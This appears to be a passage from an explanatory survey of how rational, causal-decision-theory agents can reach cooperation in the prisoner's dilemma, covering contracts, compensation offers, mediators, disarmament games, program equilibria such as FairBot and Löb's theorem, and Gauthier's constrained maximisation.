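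Each player would like to save money by offering slightly less. According to Cheng-Zhong Qin's conditions, which Charness and colleagues report, only offers of exactly 2 each lead to cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with these payoffs. At 2, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent between the two moves and cooperates only if they break the tie that way, which CDT permits but does not require. Varian also assumes that the players know what benefits and costs they impose on each other. If Row underestimated Column's gain from defecting, her offer would be too low to change his move.

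Andreoni and Varian (1999) tested the mechanism in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a game where the predicted offers were 4 and 3. Cooperation rose from 26% to 50% when people could make offers. They found the result encouraging, but saw signs that people's tastes for cooperation and equity affected their choices.

The experiment by Charness and colleagues was harder for its participants. In its three games, a player lost more by cooperating with a defector than she gained by exploiting a cooperator. Offers could therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium while mutual defection remained one too. In each of nine sessions, 16 students played 25 rounds with changing partners.

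| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without offers | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation with offers | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Both cooperated, after offers that fit a cooperative subgame-perfect equilibrium | 54% | 60% | 29% |

Players responded to offers much as a CDT agent would. Each extra unit a player stood to receive raised her chance of cooperating by 3 or 4 percentage points, while the amount she had offered to pay had no detectable effect. She owes that amount if her partner cooperates, whatever she does herself, so it shouldn't affect her move. But players were also more likely to cooperate if the two offers were equal, and many pairs failed to reach the better equilibrium even after making suitable offers. The experimenters recruited students with high grades or majors in mathematics or science, so other groups might do worse.

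### When players may offer anything

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, found that voluntary offers can fail even when everyone is fully informed and courts enforce every promise. Their result differs from Varian's because they let Row's payment depend on her own move as well as Column's, while in Varian's mechanism it depends only on Column's.

Suppose Column has offered to pay Row 2 if she cooperates. Instead of making the matching offer, Row promises to pay Column 2 if both cooperate and 1.1 if only one of them does.

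| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row has made defection dominant for herself. Column can see this, and he gets 1.1 by cooperating with a defector but only 1 by defecting too. He therefore cooperates, and she gets 3.9, more than mutual cooperation would give her.

Column can't prevent this by making a different offer. Whatever he promises Row for an outcome, she can promise to pay back in that outcome, which restores the original game. She can then promise him a further 1.1 if he cooperates while she defects. Either player can get as close to 4 as they like by reducing this last payment towards 1. Mutual cooperation yields only 6 between them, so no pair of offers can satisfy both players.

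*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers (2013)* summarises the general result that an equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player at least their *solo payoff*, the amount they could get if they alone could make offers. Here that amount is 4, so mutual defection without offers does not survive either.

Offers of this kind can even lower the total payoff in a game that would have gone well without them. Geffner and colleagues give a version of chicken in which one equilibrium yields 1 to the first player, who swerves, and 2 to the second, who drives straight on. If the first player promises to pay 20 in that outcome, she has a strong reason not to swerve. The second player then swerves instead, so the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. The first player gains 1, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

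The compensation mechanism therefore depends on a rule against offers that vary with the payer's own move. The researchers imposed this rule in the experiments, but CDT agents who were free to write any offer would have a reason to make such offers. Jackson and Wilkie concluded that their result helps explain why people restrict the contracts they allow, use bonding agents and submit to binding adjudication.

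### Requiring consent

One fix is to let a contract take effect only if everyone accepts it. In *CoopEval*, which tests contracts and other mechanisms on language models, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to Yamada (2003). They add that some kinds of contract, which Haupt and colleagues (2024) studied, rule out wasteful outcomes but can divide the gains very unequally.

Both effects appear if Row proposes a contract that Column can only accept or reject. Her best proposal is that both cooperate, that any defector pays heavy damages, and that Column pays her 1.9. Column accepts because he gets 1.1, more than the 1 he expects without a contract, and Row gets 4.9. Under this rule Row no longer wants to defect, because mutual cooperation produces the largest total and she keeps nearly all of the gain.

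Geffner and colleagues show that an equal division is possible if both players make offers and either can then cancel all of them. The players plan to accept the agreed offers and to vote to cancel if any others are made. If Row tries the offer that would have earned her 3.9, both vote to cancel, and she gets 1. The plan is weakest at Column's vote, because he would get 1.1 if her offer stood. Voting to cancel leaves him no worse off only because he expects Row to cancel as well. If he thought there was any chance she would accept, he would do better to accept too.

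Geffner and colleagues think it is unrealistic that players could cancel binding contracts. They propose instead that players make commitments in small stages. In each stage, a player can add only a limited amount to what she will give up in any given outcome, either by paying it to the other player or by destroying it. The stages continue only while everyone agrees, and earlier commitments stay in force if someone stops.

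Suppose the limit is 0.5. In each of five stages, Row and Column both promise to destroy another 0.5 of their own payoff if they defect on a cooperator. By the end, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2.5 instead of 5, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, and the players use it as the punishment. If Row departs from the plan, Column ends the process and both defect. Row would have to offer Column more than 1 to make him cooperate with a defector, and the limit prevents her from offering that much in a single stage.

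Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this protocol can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than the original equilibrium. They do not claim that players will necessarily reach such a division. One reason they give for optimism is that players may follow evidential decision theory. A CDT agent can't use that reason, and needs evidence that the other player will go along.

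Tewolde and colleagues note that there is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone rejects the contract and defects. If Row is sure that Column will refuse to sign, her signature makes no difference. But suppose the contract takes effect only if both sign, would then make cooperation dominant, and signing does not itself lower a player's payoff. Row then gains 2 by signing if Column signs and loses nothing if he doesn't, so any chance that he will sign is enough reason for her to sign.

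Whether to propose an agreement also depends on the cost of arranging it. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* distinguishes between proposers who pay this cost only if the other player accepts and proposers who must pay it in advance. With a cost of 0.5 and a gain of 2, Row should always propose if she pays only on acceptance. If she must pay in advance, she should propose only if the chance of acceptance is above 1/4. In the evolutionary model in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), agreements on compensation produced substantial cooperation when the cost of arranging them was within certain limits.

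### Mediators

A mediator can support cooperation without fines or payments. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), players may delegate their move to a trusted third party that announces in advance how it will play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates himself | Column defects himself |
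|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates herself** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects herself** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players delegate to the mediator, each gets 3. If Row takes back her move, the mediator defects for Column, so Row gets 1 if she defects and 0 if she cooperates. The two players also can't both do better by leaving together, because no outcome gives both more than 3.

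Delegating is also safe. Row gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting if Column doesn't delegate, and 2 more if he does. A CDT agent should therefore delegate if she thinks there is any chance that the other player will. If she is certain that he won't, she is indifferent, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium here too.

The mediator needs to know who has delegated and to control their moves, but it doesn't need to observe the moves of players who haven't delegated. If Row could delegate and then secretly override the mediator, she would get 5 by defecting against Column, and the arrangement would fail.

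Mistakes about who has delegated matter less. Suppose the mediator mistakenly treats a lone delegator as having a partner 10% of the time, and so cooperates for her. A player who stays out and defects against a delegator then gets 1.4 on average, still well below the 3 she would get by delegating too. But delegating alone now yields 0.9 on average instead of 1, so Row should delegate only if she thinks the chance that Column will is above about 6%.

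### Giving up options step by step

Players can also remove their own options. Giving up defection all at once fails for the same reason as an unconditional promise. If Row destroys her ability to defect, Column has no reason to destroy his. Deng and Conitzer (2017) studied *disarmament games*, in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, neither player should have a reason to stop at any point. Determining whether a suitable sequence exists is computationally hard in general, but players can always reach cooperation if they can also give up mixed strategies, which are particular ways of randomising between moves.

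In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can do this by lowering the highest probability with which she is able to defect. Let Row's limit be x and Column's y. Each still defects as often as the limits allow, so Row's expected payoff is

3 + 2x − 3y − xy.

Both limits start at 1. If Row lowers hers to 0.8, her payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 and Column's rises to 1.8. If Column leaves his limit at 1, Row stops lowering hers, and he keeps 1.8. If he also lowers his to 0.8, each gets 1.56, and they can keep lowering their limits to move towards a payoff of 3 each.

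The cuts have to be small. If both limits are at 0.2 and Row halves hers to 0.1, Column can stop and keep 3.08, more than he would ever get by continuing. If each player instead cuts their limit by a fifth every time, a player who stops always gets less than the 3 that both would approach by continuing.

That holds only if neither player can foresee a last cut. The last cut would bring nothing in return, so the process would unravel by backward induction, as in a repeated game with a known end. Schelling similarly proposed splitting large mutual donations into small instalments so that neither donor risks much at a time. His proposal has the same problem with the last instalment.

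Each cut must also be verifiable, and nobody can check a limit on a probability by watching a single move. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the idea suits AI systems better, because such systems could commit, one after the other, to lines of code that exclude certain strategies.

### Waived penalties, lossy payments and dishonest enforcers

The players may agree to cancel a contract before it is enforced. Suppose Row defects on Column and owes 3 units to an outside party. If the contract is enforced, she ends with 2 and he with 0. If she pays him 1.5 to cancel it, she ends with 3.5 and he with 1.5, so both prefer to cancel. Row can foresee this, and 3.5 is more than she would get by cooperating. If the players always split the saving equally, the fine has to exceed 4 to deter her. Promises to destroy part of one's own payoff can be cancelled in the same way, but damages paid to Column leave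 no room for such a deal, because every unit Row saves is a unit he loses.

Payments must also be worth something to the recipient. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object that only its owner is emotionally attached to. Suppose each payment is worth half as much to the recipient as to the giver. In the compensation mechanism, each player must then give up 4 to provide a reward worth 2. Both cooperate, and each ends with 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, the same as if both had defected. Damages are less affected by this problem, because nobody has to pay them while both players cooperate.

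The enforcer may also be selfish. If a third party holds deposits of 3 from each player and expects no further business, it gains most by keeping all 6, and players who foresee this will not hand over the money. If it instead earns a fee of 0.5 from each pair it serves, and would lose all later business by stealing once, the future fees outweigh the deposits when δ is at least 12/13, or about 0.92. A mediator faces a similar temptation, since Column would pay it up to 2 to defect on his behalf while cooperating for Row.

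Two players who will never meet again can rely on a third party that expects to stay in business and so has a reputation to protect. If there is no such party, they need a commitment that each can check directly. Revealing a program's code can sometimes provide one.

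## Programs that read each other's code

Suppose Row and Column each write a program to play for them. Each program takes the other's code as input and returns one of the two moves, and the players then get the usual payoffs. McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) studied versions of this *program game*, and Tennenholtz (2004) named its Nash equilibria *program equilibria*. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

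Column's program reads Row's, so Row's choice of program helps cause Column's move. Row can therefore make her cooperation conditional on his, even though both programs move at the same time and no court enforces the arrangement.

Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for this game, as *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes. With the payoffs used here, any feasible pair that gives each player more than 1 can arise in a program equilibrium. That includes 3 each, but also many unequal pairs.

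### Recognising a copy

The simplest program that supports cooperation compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two match character for character and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot.

If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Row submits anything else, the codes no longer match, so Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she loses at least 2 by switching. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

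This cooperation fails if the programs differ even trivially. If Row adds a comment to her copy, or writes it in Python while Column writes his in C++, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Row could give her program a list of other programs to accept, but she would have to think of them all beforehand. Players can avoid this problem by agreeing on an exact text, but they may not be free to use the same one. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the programs managing two charitable funds may need different code because the funds support different causes.

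### Proving that the other program will cooperate

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, neither finishes, because each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on.

Barasz and colleagues instead describe a program, FairBot, that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about numbers. The system can also express statements about programs by coding them as numbers. As long as it proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it.

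Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to cooperate first, and one might expect both searches to fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and none of them got it right at first.

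The reason is *Löb's theorem*. Write □p for "there is a proof of p". The theorem says that if the system can prove "if there is a proof of p, then p is true", it can also prove p itself:

□(□p → p) → □p.

Let A be the statement that Row's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that Column's does. From the code, □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each part, so it would make both programs cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove all this by working through the code, which means that it can prove

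□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

The proof comes from the usual argument for Löb's theorem, which uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of L, then both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so there is also a proof that L has a proof.
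2. Combining the two gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is such a proof, both searches succeed and both programs do cooperate.
4. So if there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate. But this is exactly what L says, so steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to wait for the other, because neither runs the other. Each searches through possible proofs, one of which is a finite proof that both cooperate.

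Two FairBots are in equilibrium. If Row switches to a program that defects against Column's FairBot, his FairBot defects too and she gets 1. If she switches to one that cooperates with it, she gets at most 3, which she already gets with FairBot. Because FairBot cooperates with programs it can tell will cooperate with it, it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it would earn 5 by defecting.

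Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof requires a slightly stronger system than Peano arithmetic. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

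The table gives Row's payoff for each pair of programs.

| Row submits | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: CliqueBot | Column: FairBot | Column: PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If Column can submit only these five programs, Row never does worse with PrudentBot than with DefectBot or FairBot. This doesn't hold for all possible programs, because Column could write one that cooperates only with DefectBot.

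### Limited searches

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore studied versions of FairBot that stop once they have tried all proofs of up to k characters. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters". His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on k. Suppose the system can prove, for all k at once, that

□f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where □f(k) allows proofs of up to f(k) characters and f grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the system can prove p(k) for every k. If proofs are easy to check, it is enough that f grows faster than the logarithm of k.

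For two FairBots with the same limit, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate and f(k) is k. They defect if k is too small for any useful proof, and cooperate once k is large enough. This works because the proof has to mention k, and writing k takes only about as many characters as k has digits. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits, provided that each program allows for the length of the other's code in its search and cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates.

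A small change to FairBot's rule can turn mutual cooperation into mutual defection. Suppose a program cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other will defect. With a large enough limit, two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's. The argument is the same as before, except that Löb's theorem now makes it provable that both defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give further examples and argue that game theory is still poorly equipped for such cases.

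They left open what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered the question for one proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the seemingly generous program gets 0 against FairBot and 1 against a copy of itself.

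### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and stopped the endless regress. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as input, and copies the result.

When two of these programs play each other, each run either stops at once, with probability ε, or starts another run. The chance that this chain lasts more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. At ε = 0.01, the chain has 100 runs on average. The last run returns "cooperate", and every earlier run copies that result, so both programs always cooperate.

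Suppose Row submits DefectBot instead. Column's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates DefectBot and defects. Row's expected payoff is

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

or 1.04 at ε = 0.01. She would have got 3 by submitting a program that cooperates.

She could also try defecting only some of the time. If her program cooperates with probability c, Column's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, assuming that the simulation and the real run use independent random numbers. Her expected payoff is then

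1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

If ε is at most 1/3, this is highest at c = 1, so full cooperation is a best reply and two of these programs are in equilibrium.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. The chain of simulations corresponds to a repeated game in which another round follows with probability 1 − ε. When ε is at most 1/3, that probability is at least 2/3, the threshold for cooperation against tit for tat. Oesterheld also shows that other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs in a similar way.

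The program can also cooperate with programs of other kinds. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld proved that it cooperates with FairBot. But it can fail to cooperate with a strict PrudentBot. The program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so a PrudentBot that requires its partner to defect against DefectBot with probability above 1 − ε will defect against it.

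Three-player games are harder, since each program would need to simulate two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this can bring back the endless regress. If each run starts two more with probability 0.99, the number of runs nearly doubles at each level, and the process has about a 1% chance of finishing.

### Measuring similarity

Programs may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives a single number that measures how different the two are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or it might come from knowing that both programs share a code base.

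In its main example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent for each program. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If Row lowers hers, her program defects more often, but she also widens the gap, so Column's program defects more often too.

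Whether this deters her depends on the payoffs. Full cooperation is an equilibrium in the example, where defecting gains only 1, but not with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When both programs use a threshold of t, each cooperates with probability t. If Row lowers her threshold slightly, by x, her program's chance of cooperating falls by 2x and Column's by x. This changes her expected payoff by about (3t − 2)x, so she gains whenever t is above 2/3. In the best equilibrium with a shared threshold, each program therefore cooperates two-thirds of the time, which gives each player about 2.56 on average.

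A more sensitive measure can restore full cooperation. If the measured difference grew twice as fast as the gap between the thresholds, two thresholds of 1 would be in equilibrium with these payoffs too. More generally, the paper proves another folk theorem. With a suitable measure, a single number can support every outcome that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. In the extreme case, the number shows only whether both players submitted the agreed programs, much like CliqueBot's test.

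In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) studied players who adjust their programs gradually. Each player sets a number. Raising it makes their own program more cooperative, and makes the other player's program more cooperative by γ times as much. When both programs have about a 50% chance of cooperating, Row loses 1.5 per unit of extra cooperation by her own program and gains 3.5 per unit of extra cooperation by Column's. A selfish player therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 3/7 (1.5/3.5). Near full cooperation, γ must be above 2/3, so a player with γ between these two values can start moving towards cooperation and stop partway.

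### The designer's choice and the program's choice

When players write programs and leave them to act, CDT can favour submitting a conditional cooperator. If Row expects Column to submit FairBot, she gets 3 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot, and her choice causes the difference. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this analysis requires only the designers to be rational. It leaves open how the program itself should reason.

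Critch considers applying CDT to the program's output instead. Two FairBots run on separate computers and print their moves at the same time. Each has found a proof that the other will cooperate. What Row's program prints has no effect on what Column's prints, so from a purely causal point of view, her program would gain an extra 2 by printing "defect", given the payoffs used here.

Critch thinks this reasoning is misplaced. Column's program cooperates only because it has found a proof that Row's program cooperates, so it is logically impossible for Row's program to defect while Column's cooperates. Critch concludes that CDT is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code.

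A causal theorist can accept the logic and still reject the conclusion. FairBot follows a rule rather than choosing its output by its effects, and CDT can explain why Row would want a program that follows that rule. If Row submitted a program that chose its output by its effects, that program would defect. Column's FairBot would then find no proof of cooperation and defect too, leaving Row with 1. So a designer who uses CDT has a causal reason not to submit a program that applies CDT to its own output.

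Having readable code does not help an agent that is itself the program if it still uses CDT when it moves. Suppose Row is such an agent and Column's program can read her code. By the time she moves, his program has already read it, so her move can't affect what it read. She therefore defects. His program can predict this, so it defects too, and both players get 1.

She needs to act earlier. She could submit a separate program to play for her, or rewrite herself before Column's program reads her code. Either way, she must not be able to override the result later. The argument also changes if Column's program runs her code to find out what she will do, because the output of that run does affect his move.

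### Hidden and unreadable code

These results assume that each player runs the code they display. Suppose Row displays FairBot but secretly runs DefectBot, and Column's program detects the switch with probability v. Row gets 1 if the switch is detected and 5 if it isn't, for an average of 5 − 4v. Mutual cooperation would give her 3, so she is deterred only if v is at least 1/2.

Suppose each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player's program but makes whatever move they want. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if neither player randomises between programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program's behaviour doesn't solve the problem if the program can distinguish the test from the real game.

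Even genuine code may be too hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and moved at random. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an arbitrary program will behave if its author may be trying to deceive.

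Programs have particular difficulty proving that another program's search for a proof will fail. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is one specific program. Its search fails against FairBot, so it cooperates. But FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own limit, that a search of the same length will fail. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates or defects.

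Partial information can still help programs cooperate. In the same paper's experiments, programs received only a probability distribution over the programs they might be facing. More informative distributions generally allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, with some exceptions when programs knew very little about each other.

### Strategies in plain language

Glass avoids proofs by having players write their strategies in ordinary language. In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Language models can also write conventional programs for these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests this ability with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

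Players value each additional unit less the more they have. When two players each take a turn as dictator, their total payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 7.55, R = 6.87, P = 4.11 and S = 3.43. The gain from exploiting a sharer is therefore small compared with the gain from mutual sharing.

Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies. The winner, Mirror, shared with any strategy that would share with it, and scored 59.1 in total. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. When two other language models judged the same strategies, each matched the original decisions more than 96% of the time. These results depend on which strategies Glass included and on the payoffs.

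Like two FairBots, two Mirrors can either both share or both take without breaking their rules. Löb's theorem proves that two FairBots share, but for the Mirrors, the language model acting as judge picked sharing. Glass attributes this outcome to the judge, not to the strategies.

He also argues that the game favours functional over causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner who considered each round separately would always take. But the players choose documents rather than individual moves, and the judge applies those documents in every round. A CDT agent who expects to meet Mirror has a causal reason to submit a document that shares with Mirror, because her document affects how the other player treats her.

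### Why both players might still defect

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in most of these games. If Column submits DefectBot, Row can't get more than 1 with any program, so she has no reason to switch from DefectBot. The same is true in Glass's game if everyone always takes. The game that Todorov and colleagues studied can be an exception, because Row's number also affects Column's program. Near full defection, she loses 1 for each unit of extra cooperation by her own program and gains 4 for each unit by Column's, so she gains by moving away from mutual defection if γ is above about 1/4.

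A conditional program can be worth submitting even if the other player will almost certainly submit DefectBot. Suppose ε is 0.01, and Row thinks Column will submit Oesterheld's program with probability q and DefectBot otherwise. If Row submits Oesterheld's program, her expected payoff is 3 against the same program and 0.99 against DefectBot. If she submits DefectBot, it is 1.04 against Oesterheld's program and 1 against DefectBot. She should therefore submit Oesterheld's program if q is above about 0.5%.

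Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs spread when they earned more than average. With a library of eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was an equilibrium. With a ten-program library, 97.5% of populations did. This gives Row some reason to expect cooperation if successful programs have had time to spread, but it is weaker evidence about a first meeting between two players.

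## Changing one's own dispositions before the game

A player who submits FairBot lets a program move for her and gives up the power to overrule it. When Row has to make the move herself, she could still try to change her dispositions beforehand, so that she will cooperate and Column can tell that she will.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which such a change would save the agent's life. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, Row is dying in the desert. Column offers to drive her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If he leaves her behind, she loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

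Once Row is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and causes nothing she wants, so a CDT agent doesn't pay. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be bad news. If Row knows in the desert that she will reason this way later, she can't honestly say she will pay, and Column will almost certainly drive off.

Suppose Row can turn herself into someone who pays such debts before Column asks. A payer loses $1,000 if Column believes her, and $1,000,000 in the 1% of cases where he doesn't. Her average loss is $10,990, compared with $990,000 for someone who won't pay. The change causes Column to help her, so a CDT agent makes it if she can. She would do so even if Column were barely better than chance at spotting lies, since his accuracy only has to exceed about 50.03%.

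The case is close to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from David Hume. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by helping each other. The one whose corn ripens later won't help first, because he expects nothing in return, and both lose their harvests. A contract binding the other farmer to return the help would solve the problem. It would also be solved if he visibly changed into someone who returns help.

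### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the act with the best expected payoff. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, and acts like a straightforward maximiser with everyone else.

If everyone's disposition is visible, two constrained maximisers get 3 each when they meet, and a straightforward maximiser never gets more than 1, whichever kind they meet. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 2020) examines two arguments that Gauthier contrasted for this case. The argument for staying straightforward is the dominance argument again, that whatever the chance that others will cooperate, an agent does better by being disposed to exploit them. Gauthier rejected it because that chance depends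 on the agent's own disposition. A CDT agent can agree with him, as long as she chooses her disposition before the others see it.

Human dispositions are only partly visible. Gauthier called people *translucent*, meaning that others can read them imperfectly but better than by guessing. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakenly cooperates with a straightforward one. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

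- 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q for a constrained maximiser,
- 1 + 4rq for a straightforward maximiser.

Compared with mutual defection, recognition gains a constrained maximiser 2, and a mistake costs her 1. The same mistake gains the straightforward maximiser 4. Being constrained therefore pays if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only when the chance of mutual recognition (p) is more than 2.5 times the chance of being exploited (q). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 and straightforward ones 1.4. The required ratio rises to 6.5 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and to 51.5 if only one person in a hundred is. It never falls below 2, so agents have no reason to change if others cannot read their dispositions.

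Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that constrained maximisers may accidentally exploit each other when one misreads the other. Suppose each player reads the other correctly with probability a, independently of what the other sees. Being constrained is then advantageous if a is above about 68% when half the population is constrained, or about 86% when a tenth is.

Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's formula takes r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, being constrained is better only if more than a fifth of the others are constrained too. A population of straightforward maximisers is therefore stable, and Row again needs a reason to expect others to change their dispositions.

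Constrained maximisation may not be the best disposition available, either. A constrained maximiser cooperates with someone who would have cooperated whatever she did, and gets 3 when she could have had 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an alternative favoured by Peter Danielson, *reciprocal cooperation*, which means cooperating only with a player who would cooperate if she cooperated and defect if she defected. Reciprocal cooperators do as well with each other as constrained maximisers do, and they exploit unconditional cooperators, much as PrudentBot does. If Row is choosing a disposition for its effects and expects to meet any unconditional cooperators, she should prefer reciprocal cooperation.

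### Whether the later act is rational

Gauthier wanted to show that constrained maximisers also act rationally when they keep their side of a bargain. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition to constrained maximisation from the claim that it is rational to act on it once one has it. A CDT agent can accept the first claim and deny the second.

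Parfit also denied that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so the robber can no longer gain anything by threatening him. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational but that this didn't make the man's actions under its influence rational. Lewis said much the same of Newcomb's problem, where he thought the riches were reserved for irrational people.

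*Functional Decision Theory* grants that an agent can benefit from following a bad rule, for example if a predictor rewards exactly the people who always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. But it argues that Newcomb's problem is different, because that predictor responds only to what the agent will do and not to how she decides. The same is true of Column in the desert. The paper also notes that the hitchhiker's choice is equivalent to a Newcomb problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the $1,000,000. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Perhaps they feel that Row owes Column something for saving her life, in which case their intuition about paying isn't purely about decision theory.

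Gauthier replied to the objection by applying the test of best consequences to dispositions and calling an act rational if it expresses a rational disposition. This leaves open when to apply the test. Once Column has driven Row to the city, the straightforward disposition will serve Row best from then on, so she seems to have reason to switch back. MacIntosh has raised this objection.

In a later paper, *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed instead that an agent should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. By this test, Row should pay, because she is alive and only $1,000 poorer. But an agent whose threat has failed should usually drop it, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it.

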